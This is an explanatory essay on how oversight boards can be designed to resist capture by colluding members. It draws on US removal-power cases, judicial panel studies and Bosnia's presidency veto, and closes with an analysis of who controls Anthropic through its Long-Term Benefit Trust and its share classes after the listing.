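Italy's Constitutional Court has fifteen judges. The president chooses five, parliament five and the country's highest courts five, so no appointer chooses a majority. Any two appointers choose ten judges, but parliament needs a large majority to elect a judge, which usually forces several parties to agree on its five. The need for agreement also delays appointments. By the end of 2024, parliament had left four seats empty, and the court had only the eleven judges it needs to sit. Parliament filled the seats in February 2025.

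American presidents need the Senate's consent to appoint members of federal commissions, which makes it harder to appoint a crony but lets senators keep a seat empty. Presidents can fill many vacancies in ordinary departments with temporary officials, but The Volokh Conspiracy's *The End of Independent Agencies* (2026) points out that they can't do this on multi-member commissions.

Some bodies let members stay on after their terms expire. Broadband Breakfast's *Communications Act Could Give FCC Commissioners Firmer Legal Footing Than Slaughter* (2026) describes the case of Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephones. Her term ended in June 2026, but she can serve until the Senate confirms a successor or until the end of 2027. This keeps the seat filled, but the president and the Senate can replace the member whenever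 they agree on a successor. Alternatively, a second appointer could fill any seat that has been empty for, say, 60 days.

### Staggered terms

If all the seats expire together, whoever is in power that year can choose the whole board. Staggered terms spread the appointments out over time. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026) notes that the Federal Reserve Board's seven members serve staggered terms of 14 years. The five members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, serve staggered terms of seven years.

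The table shows how many seats one appointer can expect to fill if terms are evenly spaced and nobody leaves early.

| Board | Seats needed for a majority | Filled in four years | Filled in eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 members, 5-year terms | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 members, 7-year terms (FTC) | 3 | about 3 | 5 |
| 5 members, 10-year terms | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 members, 14-year terms (Federal Reserve Board) | 4 | 2 | 4 |

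On a five-member board that needs three votes to act, terms have to last at least ten years to keep an appointer who serves four years from filling a majority of the seats. On a seven-member board, even 14-year terms don't prevent this if the appointer serves eight years.

Members do leave early. At the FTC, the chair customarily resigns when a president from the other party takes office, although no law requires it. Rebecca Slaughter, a former FTC commissioner, told a forum in August 2026 that she had once tried to persuade a Democratic chair at another commission to stay on to preserve a Democratic majority, and that the chair had bluntly told her to drop the idea.

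Long terms also keep bad members on the board longer, but they make reappointment unnecessary. A member who wants a second term has to please the appointer towards the end of the first, so a single long term is better than two short ones.

### When branches belong to the same party

Madison expected each branch of government to defend its own power against the others. In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers*, a 2006 article, law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argue that political parties changed this. A legislator's career depends more on the party's success than on the power of the legislature. When one party controls both Congress and the presidency, its legislators have little reason to restrain a president whose failure would hurt them too. When different parties control them, party rivalry leads the branches to check each other much as Madison hoped.

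*Beyond Powers and Branches in Separation of Powers Law* disputes the older theory on different grounds, arguing that a branch has no single interest to defend because it consists of people and smaller institutions with different incentives.

The evidence on congressional investigations mostly supports Levinson and Pildes. David Mayhew, a political scientist, found in 1991 that Congress held major investigations of the executive about as often under one-party control as under divided control. But in 2008 Douglas Kriner and Liam Schwartz counted a wider range of hearings and found more and longer investigations under divided control. The number of institutions represented on an oversight body is therefore a poor guide to how many of its members are independent. If the ministry, the town council and the fire service all answer to politicians from one party, their three members may vote together.

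Many American commissions have a rule meant to prevent this. At the FTC, no more than three of the five members may belong to the same party, but that still lets one party hold the three votes needed to decide everything. The Federal Election Commission requires four votes, which prevents one party from deciding alone, but this also leads to the deadlocks described earlier.

Party-balance rules bring in members who disagree with the president, even though he could choose people from the other party who agree with him. Brian Feinstein and Daniel Hemel found this in *Partisan Balance with Bite* (2018), using estimates of appointees' political views. They also found that the effect has grown as the parties have moved apart. The same polarisation has made members vote more predictably. The Volokh Conspiracy describes commissioners dividing into reliable party blocs, so that who chairs a commission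 now often matters more than who else sits on it.

An outnumbered member can still influence a decision. In a 1998 study of the federal appeals court in Washington, Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller examined cases in which legal doctrine conflicted with the political preferences of the majority on a three-judge panel. Panels whose judges all came from one party followed the doctrine about a third of the time. Panels with one judge from the other party followed it nearly twice as often. The lone judge could write a dissent showing that the other two had ignored the law.

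Party-balance rules limit how many seats one party may hold but don't require anyone to fill the rest. The FTC's rule, for example, allows three members of one party and two vacant seats. A president who can dismiss the other party's members can create those vacancies.

### The end of *Humphrey's Executor*

For most of the past century, the law stopped presidents from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The 1914 statute that created the commission lets the president remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed a commissioner, William Humphrey, without citing any of these grounds. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the restriction, reasoning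 that the FTC's work was mostly like that of a court or a legislature.

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not claim that they had neglected their duties. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that result by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, striking down the restriction on removal and overruling *Humphrey's Executor*.

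Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, and that the president must be able to remove at will the officials who use it on his behalf. Roberts concluded that the FTC uses executive power because it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in federal court.

Any American federal commission that could order a company to stop would probably use executive power in the same sense. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of commissions without cause. Those commissions include the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, if the dissenting justices are right about how far the decision reaches. A designer can no longer count on a statute to protect such members from removal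 when they resist the president.

The decision leaves Congress some room to protect the members of bodies that only investigate and inform. Roberts contrasted the power to sue with investigative powers that merely help Congress, and said that not every office Congress creates carries executive power. The dissent lists the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents but can't fine anyone, among the agencies at risk. The board's members seem to have a better argument for protection than the FTC's did. This is awkward for a designer, because the members Congress may still be able to protect serve on the bodies with the least power to stop anybody.

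The Federal Reserve may be another exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided on the same day by five votes to four, the Supreme Court let Lisa Cook keep her seat on the Federal Reserve Board because the president had not given her enough notice or a chance to respond. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the decision as upholding the board's protection from removal without cause. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) argues instead that the Court has not finally settled the constitutional question. Either way, the Court tied the exception to the history of central banking, so few other bodies could use it.

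### Why a government should be able to dismiss overseers

Roberts's argument about accountability is also persuasive outside American constitutional law. Voters who dislike what a department does can blame the president and elect a different one, but if a protected board does the same thing, nobody they can vote out is clearly responsible. Roberts also argues that members of a commission freed from the president tend to become more dependent on Congress, so the commission is still subject to politics.

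Removal can also be a remedy for collusion, but protection from dismissal helps corrupt members as much as honest ones. Suppose two members of the plant board take bribes, the tank leaks, and the town elects a government that promises to clean up the board. If removal requires proof of misconduct and the bribes left no trace, the new government may have to work with those two members for years.

In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor accepts that accountability matters but objects to putting it above continuity and impartiality. She points out that presidents already had other ways to influence the FTC, such as choosing its chair and shaping its budget, and could dismiss members for neglect or misconduct. She warns that without protection from removal, party-balance rules and long terms become much less effective. After the dismissals, the FTC had only Republican members.

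The effect of a president's power to dismiss a board's members depends on whom the board oversees. If it supervises chemical plants in which the president has no interest, the power mainly makes the members answer to voters. If it supervises the president's own conduct, or a company whose success the president has promised, the power lets the overseen party or its ally choose the overseers. Voters are a weak protection in that case because they may learn of a wrongful approval only after a plant has leaked.

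### What a quorum can still do

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could set quorum rules, or voting thresholds high enough to require support from the minority party. A president who dismissed the minority members would then have a commission that couldn't act. How well this deters dismissals depends on whether the president wants the commission to act.

At the FCC, the quorum rule works as a deterrent against dismissing members. The commission needs three members present to make major rules, and its only members are Gomez and two Republicans. Blair Levin, a former FCC chief of staff, doubts that the president will dismiss Gomez, because that would halt changes to broadcast ownership rules that the Republican chair wants. The deterrent would disappear if the Senate confirmed a third Republican.

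The National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers and unions, needs a quorum to decide cases, but that didn't stop President Trump from removing Gwynne Wilcox, a member, in 2025. The board then lacked a quorum for about a year while hundreds of cases waited. The Volokh Conspiracy notes that employers can lose from such paralysis too, because the board can't rule in their favour or overturn earlier decisions they dislike.

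A quorum therefore protects members best when the overseen party needs the board's approval, as it would with a licence that expires every year.

### Who may remove whom

*Trump v. Slaughter* applies to federal officials who use executive power, not to the boards of other countries, American states or private organisations. Designers of those boards can separate the power to appoint from the power to remove. A minister who wanted to remove a member might have to show a court that the member had neglected their duties. The member would get notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, and could keep the seat until the court ruled. If the member was removed, whoever originally filled the seat would choose the replacement, so the minister couldn't gain a vote by removing somebody else's appointee.

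It may be safe to let appointers recall their own members at will, if each appointer has only one seat. The rule that protects a board of five against any two parties already assumes that each member votes exactly as their appointer wishes. Recall gives an appointer no extra votes, and it lets the town's residents press their council to replace a member who has approved a dangerous plant. The board loses some independent judgement, since the engineers' member could no longer defy the association over a valve and expect to keep the seat. If one appointer controls three seats, the power to recall their occupants guarantees it a majority that would otherwise be only probable.

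## Giving the outvoted member a remedy

On the original three-member plant board, no voting rule can protect the engineers' member against the other two. That member needs rights they can use alone. Members of larger boards need such rights too, because on a board of five, two colluders and a colleague who misreads the inspector's report can outvote the other two members.

The table lists five such rights, from the weakest to the strongest.

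| Right | What the member must show | Who decides next |
|---|---|---|
| See the documents | Nothing beyond a seat on the board | A court, if somebody withholds them |
| Publish a dissent | Reasons | Nobody has to, though readers may act |
| Refer the decision to an outside forum | That the decision probably breaks a rule | The forum |
| Suspend the decision for a fixed time | That harm could come before the forum rules | The forum, before the suspension runs out |
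| Start removal proceedings | Evidence of misconduct by named members | The members who are not accused, or a court |

The stronger rights need more proof, and the member often has to use the weaker ones to get it.

### Seeing the documents

A member should not have to give grounds for suspicion before seeing a document, because the document itself may contain them. Company law in Delaware, where many large American firms are registered, lets a single director inspect the company's records for any purpose reasonably related to the job. If the company refuses, the director can ask a court to order it to comply.

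This right loses much of its value if enforcement is slow. Since 1928, American law has let any seven members of the House of Representatives' oversight committee demand information from a federal agency. In 2017 the committee's Democrats, then in the minority, asked for records about Donald Trump's lease of the government building that housed his Washington hotel. The agency refused and they sued. The case reached the Supreme Court in 2023, a year after Trump's company had sold the lease, and the Democrats dropped it before the justices heard it.

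Two colluders can also limit what the outvoted member is able to find. They can ask the inspector to report by telephone, or have the chair's staff send out a thick file an hour before the vote. The board could require inspectors to send every report to all members at once, and treat a licence as invalid unless every member received the report at least four days before the vote. Colluders who want a licence would then need the engineers' member to have the papers by then.

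That rule does nothing when the colluders want to keep a running plant open, because they don't need a valid decision. For that case, each member should be able to send an inspector to the plant without asking the others.

### Whether a dissent restrains the other two

The best-known evidence that a lone dissenter can restrain two colleagues is the study of Washington's federal appeals court described earlier, Cross and Tiller's *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine*. The cases dated from 1991 to 1995 and concerned *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision that told judges to accept a federal agency's reading of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable. (The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024.)

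Cross and Tiller classed each judge by the appointing president's party. They usually classed an agency's decision as liberal if an industry group was challenging it, and conservative if a public interest group was. They could then identify cases in which *Chevron* required a panel's majority to accept a decision it probably disliked. The table gives the share of cases in which the panel accepted the agency's reading.

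| Panel | Majority probably liked the agency's decision | Majority probably disliked it |
|---|---|---|
| All three judges from one party | 10 of 14 (71%) | 7 of 21 (33%) |
| Two from one party, one from the other | 37 of 44 (84%) | 47 of 76 (62%) |

The right-hand column matters most. The difference between its two rows is statistically significant, but it rests on only 21 cases from single-party panels. If two of them had gone the other way, the difference would no longer be significant. The measure is also rough, because the study counts every rejection of an agency's reading as disobedience, even though *Chevron* let judges reject a reading that contradicted the plain words of the law.

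A much larger study, Barnett, Boyd and Walker's *Administrative Law's Political Dynamics* (2018), did not find the effect. It examined more than 1,600 decisions by all the federal appeals courts from 2003 to 2013. Mixed panels were no more likely than single-party panels to follow *Chevron* against their politics, and the small differences were in the opposite direction. Barnett and colleagues suggest that judges may have come to accept *Chevron* more since the early 1990s, or that the earlier result reflected one court over five years. The larger study deserves more weight, so a designer should not assume that a lone dissenter will make two colleagues follow the rules.

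A lone member may still shift results a little. *Judges Judging Judges* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2025) found that in published decisions after 2000, replacing one Republican appointee with a Democratic one on an all-Republican appeal panel raised the reversal rate for Republican trial judges by 2.4 percentage points. Replacing two raised it by 6.5 points, and replacing all three by about 13. The overall reversal rate was 37%. These figures measure who won, so they don't show whether the panels followed the law.

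Cross and Tiller doubt that the majorities they studied feared being overruled. The Supreme Court reviews very few cases, and it had a Republican majority at the time, yet Republican panels often accepted liberal decisions by agencies. Cross and Tiller think it more likely that the third judge made the other two notice that they were rationalising. If so, a third member could help correct colleagues who are honest but biased, but is unlikely to stop colleagues who have taken a bribe, since they already know their decision is wrong.

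Against real colluders, a dissent therefore has to work by bringing in somebody else. Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec's *Signaling and Counter-Signaling in the Judicial Hierarchy* studies when a dissent leads all the active judges of an American appeals court to rehear a panel's case. They rehear only about 1% of cases. A judge who breaks with natural allies is more believable than one who would have objected anyway. The chance of a rehearing was 17% when the dissenter's politics were close to the majority's and 3% when they were far apart.

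The political distance between the full court and the panel made an even bigger difference. A dissent raised the chance of a rehearing by about 46 percentage points when the two were far apart, but by only about three when they were close.

An engineers' member who votes against every licence will have trouble getting attention for an objection that matters. So will a member who can only take the dissent to the minister who appointed one of the colluders. The colluders can also weaken a dissent by calling the inspector's report confidential, or by delaying publication until the plant has opened. The member should be able to publish the dissent on the same day as the decision, leaving out only what a court has agreed to keep secret. If the board seals its votes to deter bribery, the member could send the dissent to the outside forum under seal.

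### Taking the decision outside the board

*Self-Defence for Institutions* (Barber, 2013) discusses constitutional powers that sometimes let one institution shield itself from another or repel an attack. Barber argues that the separation of powers requires these defences, even though they often go to a body that looks ill suited to hold them. Letting a member who has just lost a vote send the decision elsewhere may seem odd in a similar way.

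The same reasoning can apply to one member of a board. Immunity from being sued over an honest vote protects the member, while the right to refer a decision to a court lets them challenge it. The engineers' member is badly placed to judge a dispute they have just lost, but they only have to refer it, and the court then decides.

The right must belong to someone outside the majority. Until 1974, only the French president, the prime minister and the heads of the two houses of parliament, who were often political allies, could ask the Constitutional Council to review a new law. A reform that year gave the same right to any sixty members of either house. Opposition members now routinely refer laws to the Council, and the president can't sign a referred law until the Council has ruled, normally within a month.

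A board's founding law should explicitly allow a single member to go to court, though in some countries even that may not be enough. In 1997 the US Supreme Court ruled that six members of Congress who had voted against a law could not challenge it in court. The law allowed members to sue, but the Court held that the law had not injured these six personally. An American federal board would be safer if someone living beside the plant could also bring the case, using evidence from the outvoted member.

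Two colluders have other ways to defeat a referral. They can withdraw the licence just before the hearing and issue a slightly different one, so the court should be able to rule on the replacement in the same case. They can also rely on judges' deference to experts. If the court asks only whether a reasonable board could have called the corrosion superficial, two members and a friendly consultant can probably satisfy it. The court should give the majority's technical judgement less weight when a member with relevant expertise has dissented, and should appoint its own engineer to inspect the valve.

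### Bosnia's vital interest veto

In the three-member presidency of Bosnia and Herzegovina, one member can refer a decision to another body and suspend it at the same time. The peace agreement that ended the 1992–95 war divided the country into two Entities, the Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina and the Republika Srpska. Voters in the Federation elect a Bosniac (Bosnian Muslim) member and a Croat member, and those in the Republika Srpska elect a Serb. The three are supposed to seek consensus, but any two can outvote the third.

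The procedure appears in the *Provisional Rules of Procedure of the Presidency of Bosnia and Herzegovina* (1996) from the Office of the High Representative (OHR), an international official who oversees the peace agreement. An outvoted member has three days to declare a decision "destructive of a vital interest" of the Entity that elected them. The decision can't take effect in the meantime, and it goes immediately to politicians from the member's own Entity or people. If two-thirds of them confirm the declaration within ten days, the decision lapses. Otherwise the other two members may adopt it. A lone member can therefore delay a decision by about thirteen days, but can't block it permanently without the two-thirds vote.

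On present numbers, and if everybody votes, the three members face these forums:

| Member who objects | Who decides | Votes needed to confirm | Refusals that defeat the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serb | The 83 members of the Republika Srpska's National Assembly | 56 | 28 |
| Bosniac | The 23 Bosniac delegates in the Federation's House of Peoples | 16 | 8 |
| Croat | The 23 Croat delegates in the same house | 16 | 8 |

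The member doesn't have to prove anything, and the constitution doesn't define a vital interest. To defeat a veto, two colluders would have to persuade some of the dissenter's own people to refuse or stay away, or try to stop the forum from meeting, because ten days without a decision has the same effect as a refusal. They might also claim that a decision falls outside the veto, which covers only certain subjects, chiefly foreign policy, trade, customs, monetary policy and the finances of the central state.

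Several smaller rules make the veto usable. The chair must send out an agenda at least four days before a meeting, and the other members can add items until two days before. Two members can hold a meeting, so they could decide something while the third is ill or abroad. The absent member therefore sends an official, who can't vote but must pass on proposed decisions without delay. Without that rule, the three days could run out before the member heard of the decision. The 1996 rules also gave members immunity for acts within their authority, which is one of Barber's shields.

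However, outsiders may attend a meeting only if all three members agree, which would help colluders. On a plant board with the same rule, two members could keep the inspector out.

In practice, the veto has given the Republika Srpska a strong hold over foreign policy. Milorad Dodik, the Serb member from 2018 to 2022, led the largest party in the assembly that judged his objections, and the assembly backed his vetoes. The prospect of a veto can be enough to prevent a decision. Bosnia has never recognised Kosovo's independence, mainly because Serb leaders oppose it, and the other two members know that the Serb member would veto any attempt.

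Whether this is obstruction or protection depends on what one thinks the presidency is for. The peace agreement was meant to stop two peoples from imposing foreign policy on the third, and the veto does that. But it doesn't test whether an objection is justified, because the forum answers to the same voters as the member who objects. An oversight body needs a different kind of forum because it has to decide whether a valve is safe, and neither the engineers' association nor the ministry is entitled to settle that alone.

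The veto also does not help against two members who refuse to act. After the election of October 2018, Dodik wanted the presidency to nominate his party's candidate to lead the national government. The other two members held back the nomination because they first wanted Bosnia to send NATO a programme of planned reforms, which Dodik opposed. The country did not get a new government until December 2019. The two were open about their reasons, so this was not collusion, but Dodik's veto would have been equally useless against a secret agreement not to act, because he had no decision to suspend.

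The plant board has the same gap. The engineers' member can suspend a new licence, but if the other two vote against closing a plant that is already running, suspending that vote leaves it running. To cover both cases, one member must be able to put the plant in its safer state for a fixed time, which for a running plant means ordering a short closure.

Finally, the right belongs only to the three peoples who hold seats. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Bosnia discriminated against a Roma man and a Jewish man by barring them from standing for the presidency. Calhoun's scheme had the same fault, but much worse. The workers inside the plant have no member of their own on the plant board, so nobody can use these rights specifically on their behalf.

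### Removing colluders when they cannot vote

Members keep their seats when their decision is suspended. Removing them requires a vote in which they take no part. It also requires stronger evidence than suspension does, because it punishes a person.

If only one accused party has to stand aside, another can protect it, as the European Union's experience shows. The EU can suspend a government's voting rights for a serious and persistent breach of its basic values. The accused government has no vote on whether there has been a breach, but all the others must agree that there has. The European Commission began proceedings against Poland in December 2017, and the European Parliament began them against Hungary nine months later. Hungary said openly that it would veto any sanctions on Poland, though a secret promise would have protected Poland just as well. The EU closed Poland's case in 2024 without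 having suspended its voting rights.

When a member suspects two others of colluding, the remedy is to accuse them together and bar both from voting in either case. On a board of three, that leaves only the accuser to vote, and the accuser can't fairly decide alone, so the case has to go to a court.

A board of five that needs three votes can handle the case itself if it doesn't lower the threshold when members stand aside. If an honest member accuses the two colluders, the three honest members can remove them by voting unanimously. But the colluders could also accuse two honest members at once, leaving themselves and one honest colleague to vote. With the threshold still at three, that colleague can block their removal. If two votes were enough, the colluders could remove both honest members and then control the board.

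An accused member should be able to vote on the board's other business until an outside forum finds there is a case to answer. Otherwise the colluders could accuse two colleagues on the morning of a vote on closing the plant, leaving only one honest member, who could not close it alone.

It would be fairer if the accuser did not vote either, but that would leave only two voters on a board of five. That is too few, so a court is the better choice there as well. The court can remove one accused member and clear the other, and it can order both to produce their messages and bank records. The colluders' best defence would be to destroy those records first, so the order should reach them before the accusation does.

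Outsiders have removed members of Bosnia's presidency. The High Representative dismissed Ante Jelavić, the Croat member, in 2001 for his part in an attempt to set up separate Croat self-government. Another High Representative dismissed Dragan Čović in 2005, after prosecutors charged him with corruption. Neither the two men nor their colleagues could block the removals. But Bosnians had not elected these officials, and voters returned Čović to the presidency in 2014. An oversight body would do better with a judge who hears both sides and gives reasons that a higher court can review.

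### Conditions for a working remedy

The forum must not depend on either colluder. If the minister of industry appoints one member of the plant board and also appoints the tribunal that hears appeals, the engineers' member needs another court. A designer can check who appoints, pays and can dismiss the forum's judges, as with the board's members. Having a clerk assign the judge by lot after the referral also helps, because the colluders then don't know in advance whom to approach. The forum should not depend on the dissenter either, or it will become a second veto, as it has in Bosnia.

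The member must also get the evidence in time to use it. Bosnia's three days start when the presidency adopts a decision, but a board that handles technical files should start the period when the member receives the complete file. The evidence required should match the remedy. A secret agreement is very hard to prove, so the member shouldn't have to prove one to stop a licence. It should be enough to show that the board's rules forbid running a plant with a corroded valve and that this plant has one. Only removing a member should require proof of bad faith.

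The remedy has to come before the harm is irreversible, because a court can't undo a chlorine leak by cancelling a licence. A suspension should therefore last until the court's deadline for ruling. If the plant closes for two weeks and the court takes six months, the company can reopen it and run it for more than five months before the court rules. The board's law could give the court ten days to make a first ruling and let it extend the closure if the danger looks real. If the court misses the deadline, the plant should stay closed for a further short period so that the colluders don't gain by delaying the hearing.

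Suppose closing for a day costs the company 1 million and a leak would cost the town 500 million. A ten-day closure is then worth ordering if it has more than a one-in-fifty chance of preventing a leak. A member acting alone can reasonably make that judgement for ten days, but a mistake costs more with every extension, so somebody else should decide whether to continue.

Any right that one person can use alone also needs limits, because a competitor could pay the engineers' member to close a safe plant. If the member can order a new ten-day closure whenever the last one ends, the plant could stay closed indefinitely. The board could require new evidence for each further closure and make the member publish signed reasons every time. The court should be able to end a groundless closure within a day or two.

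Fines for mistaken closures would deter honest members more than corrupt ones, who could ask the competitor to pay. A better penalty would be to suspend a member's power to close the plant for one year after the court has found two of that member's closures groundless. The member should keep the rights to see documents, to dissent and to go to court. Otherwise the company could provoke two false alarms to escape scrutiny by the only member who understands valves.

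## Stopping two parties from rewriting the rules

Suppose the plant board has five members, each from a different party, and needs three votes to act, so no two members can control it. But the law that created the board lets two of those parties, the minister of industry and the town council, change its rules by joint agreement. They lower the threshold to two votes, and the next day their two members license the plant without a third member's support.

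Two parties can rewrite the rules by amending the charter, the document that sets out a body's powers and voting rules, but they might also replace the members, dissolve the body or move its powers to a new one that they control. Colluders will use the easiest route, so a designer has to check them all. In Delaware, for example, courts have let companies use a merger to strip a class of shareholders of rights, even though the class could have blocked an ordinary amendment that did the same. Lawyers who know this write charters that require the class's consent to mergers as well as amendments that would remove its rights.

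### Making rules harder to change than to use

The usual defence is to require more votes for an amendment than for a decision. But the condition against wrongful blocking applies to amendments too, so an amendment can't require more than *n* − *k* votes, where *n* − *k* is the number of members who aren't colluding. The table shows the limits with two colluders.

| Members | Simple majority | Highest safe amendment threshold | The same with one seat empty |
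|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 | none |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 9 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

A board of seven can decide by four votes and amend its rules by five. Two colluders would then need three more votes to weaken the rules, while the other five members could still repair a mistake on their own. A board of five that decides by three votes can't require four for amendments, because two colluders could then block a repair. To make its rules harder to change, it has to give an outside body, such as a legislature, a say.

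The higher threshold must also protect the clause that sets it. Otherwise four members of the board of seven can repeal the five-vote rule and then rewrite everything else. The US Constitution may have this gap. It forbids any amendment that takes away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent, but it doesn't expressly protect the ban itself. Legal scholars disagree about whether one amendment could repeal the ban and a second could then reduce the state's vote.

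The Senate rule illustrates another defence, requiring the consent of whoever would lose by the change. On the plant board, nobody could abolish the engineers' seat unless the engineers' association agreed. Requiring only the board's consent would protect the seat less well, because two colluders and one mistaken colleague could approve its abolition. But the association's veto could also preserve a seat it no longer deserves. If the association dwindled to a few engineers on the company's payroll, it could still veto its own removal.

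A delay makes it harder to change the rules to win a particular case. Sweden's parliament has to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election between the two votes. A board could make an amendment take effect after a year and exclude any case already open, so the company would still have to get this year's licence under the current rules. The delay only helps if people hear about the change, so the board should publish the full text and the names of those who voted for it when the delay begins.

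Somebody also has to be able to go to court when two parties ignore these rules. If only the minister and the council can enforce the charter, they can safely break it together. The right to sue should belong to people who don't need either party's permission and have enough at stake to use it, such as the residents near the plant.

### When a rule is too hard to change

Each of these defences also makes mistakes in the rules harder to fix. Under the Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, an amendment needed the consent of all thirteen states. In 1782 Rhode Island's refusal was enough to block an import duty that Congress wanted in order to pay its debts. The politicians who replaced the Articles a few years later wrote a new constitution that took effect once nine states had ratified it, rather than seeking the consent of all thirteen.

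So a rule that is too rigid may not even last, because people with a good reason to change it learn to evade it, and people with a bad reason can then do the same. The objection to rigid rules is strongest where designers know little about what they are regulating. A board whose charter fixed its method of testing valves might still be using that method decades after engineers had found a better one.

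An oversight body should probably entrench only the clauses that stop two parties from taking over: the number of votes, the power to appoint, the outvoted member's rights and the amendment rule. Technical standards can change by ordinary vote. A scheduled review every five years would also give reformers an opportunity they don't have to fight for, but the existing rules must stay in force if the review ends in deadlock.

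### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Two developers of frontier AI have built checks of this kind into their companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, describes a trust that gives a group of experts the power, over time, to elect a majority of the company's directors.

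The Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. The founders helped choose the first ones, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). Since then, the trustees have elected their successors to one-year terms, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by a pseudonymous writer called loops. This keeps founders and investors from choosing the trustees, but it also lets a majority of the trustees replace the rest within a year.

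Empty seats make that majority smaller. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, criticized the Trust for not replacing two trustees who had left. If the three who remained decided by majority vote, two of them could have chosen both their fellow trustees and the directors the Trust elects.

A vacancy on the company's board had a similar effect in 2026. Before Anthropic listed its shares, the Trust elected four of the seven directors, common shareholders elected two and preferred shareholders (investors with special rights) elected one. One of the Trust's four directors resigned in May, and loops reported that the seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three others, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who could break a tie. Those three others could therefore win a vote even if every director elected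 by the Trust opposed them.

### What the share listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes several classes of stock with different voting rights. The Trust holds Class T, which generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors but gives it no other vote on ordinary shareholder business. A company owned by seven of the co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on everything put to shareholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Employees other than the co-founders get Class E, which carries a vote only on limited matters.

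The founders' share was a late addition to the prospectus. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares the seven drafts and finds no such share in the first. The share doesn't expire, and selling more stock to the public doesn't dilute it. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven founders can decide how to vote it. If no four agree, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. This is a sensible deadlock rule because no founder gains control by refusing to agree.

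The Trust's majority on the board may also be less secure than it looks. Stokel-Walker reports that the Trust appoints and removes four of the seven directors. But Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a partly machine-compiled version of a CTV report, gives a more complicated account:

| Directors | Who chooses them |
|---|---|
| 3 | The Trust alone |
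| 3 | Other shareholders, among whom the founders have 50.1% of the vote |
| 1 | The Trust nominates, but the board's nominating committee must consent to appointment or removal |

According to the report, the founders will probably control that committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters story, confirms that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, will sit on it. If the account is right, the Trust controls three of seven votes, and the fourth vote belongs to someone the founders accepted.

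That seventh director could also decide whether shareholders get to vote on a change to the Trust's own powers. Delaware law normally requires a company's board to approve a charter amendment before shareholders vote on it, and with the other six directors evenly divided, the seventh would have the deciding vote.

### Who can overrule the Trust

Anthropic always intended that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Long-Term Benefit Trust arrangement without the trustees' consent. It called these provisions failsafes, because the Trust was an experiment. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company had not published the details, so outsiders could not tell whether the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

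The AI Lab Watch post later quoted a clause from an older version of the company's charter that could be satisfied in either of two ways. One was a vote of 85% of all voting stock, excluding the Trust's share, so any group with just over 15% of those votes could block a change by that route. The other required approval from a set proportion of the founders' common stock, half of the shares sold to the earliest preferred investors and three-quarters of the other voting preferred stock. The post did not establish whether this clause was the failsafe Anthropic had described or whether another was in the unpublished trust agreement.

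By October 2026 the charter had changed again, and loops found nothing in it that let shareholders override the Trust. Converting the Trust's share to ordinary stock required the Trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes, so any override had to be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished. If outsiders can't read an amendment rule, they don't know which votes to watch for warning of a change.

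*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the listing gave the founders and employees a way to overrule the Trust together. Formally, this is a concurrence rule with two groups, but how well it protects the Trust depends on whether the employees are really a separate party. The founders run the company that employs them, and many employees own its shares, so both groups would lose money if the Trust's directors held back a profitable model. But employees who joined Anthropic because they worry about AI could refuse to help the founders, and a secret vote would make it easier for them to refuse.

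The founders and the Trust are the other pair to watch, because together they can elect every director (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). If the trustees came to see every question as the founders do, no director would owe their seat to anyone outside the two groups. They would not need to amend any rules, and to outsiders the structure would appear to be working as Anthropic designed it.

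Stokel-Walker says the structure is very hard to change because several parties have to agree. This requirement protects the Trust only to the extent that those parties want different things. Kevin Frazier, a law professor he interviewed, calls the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

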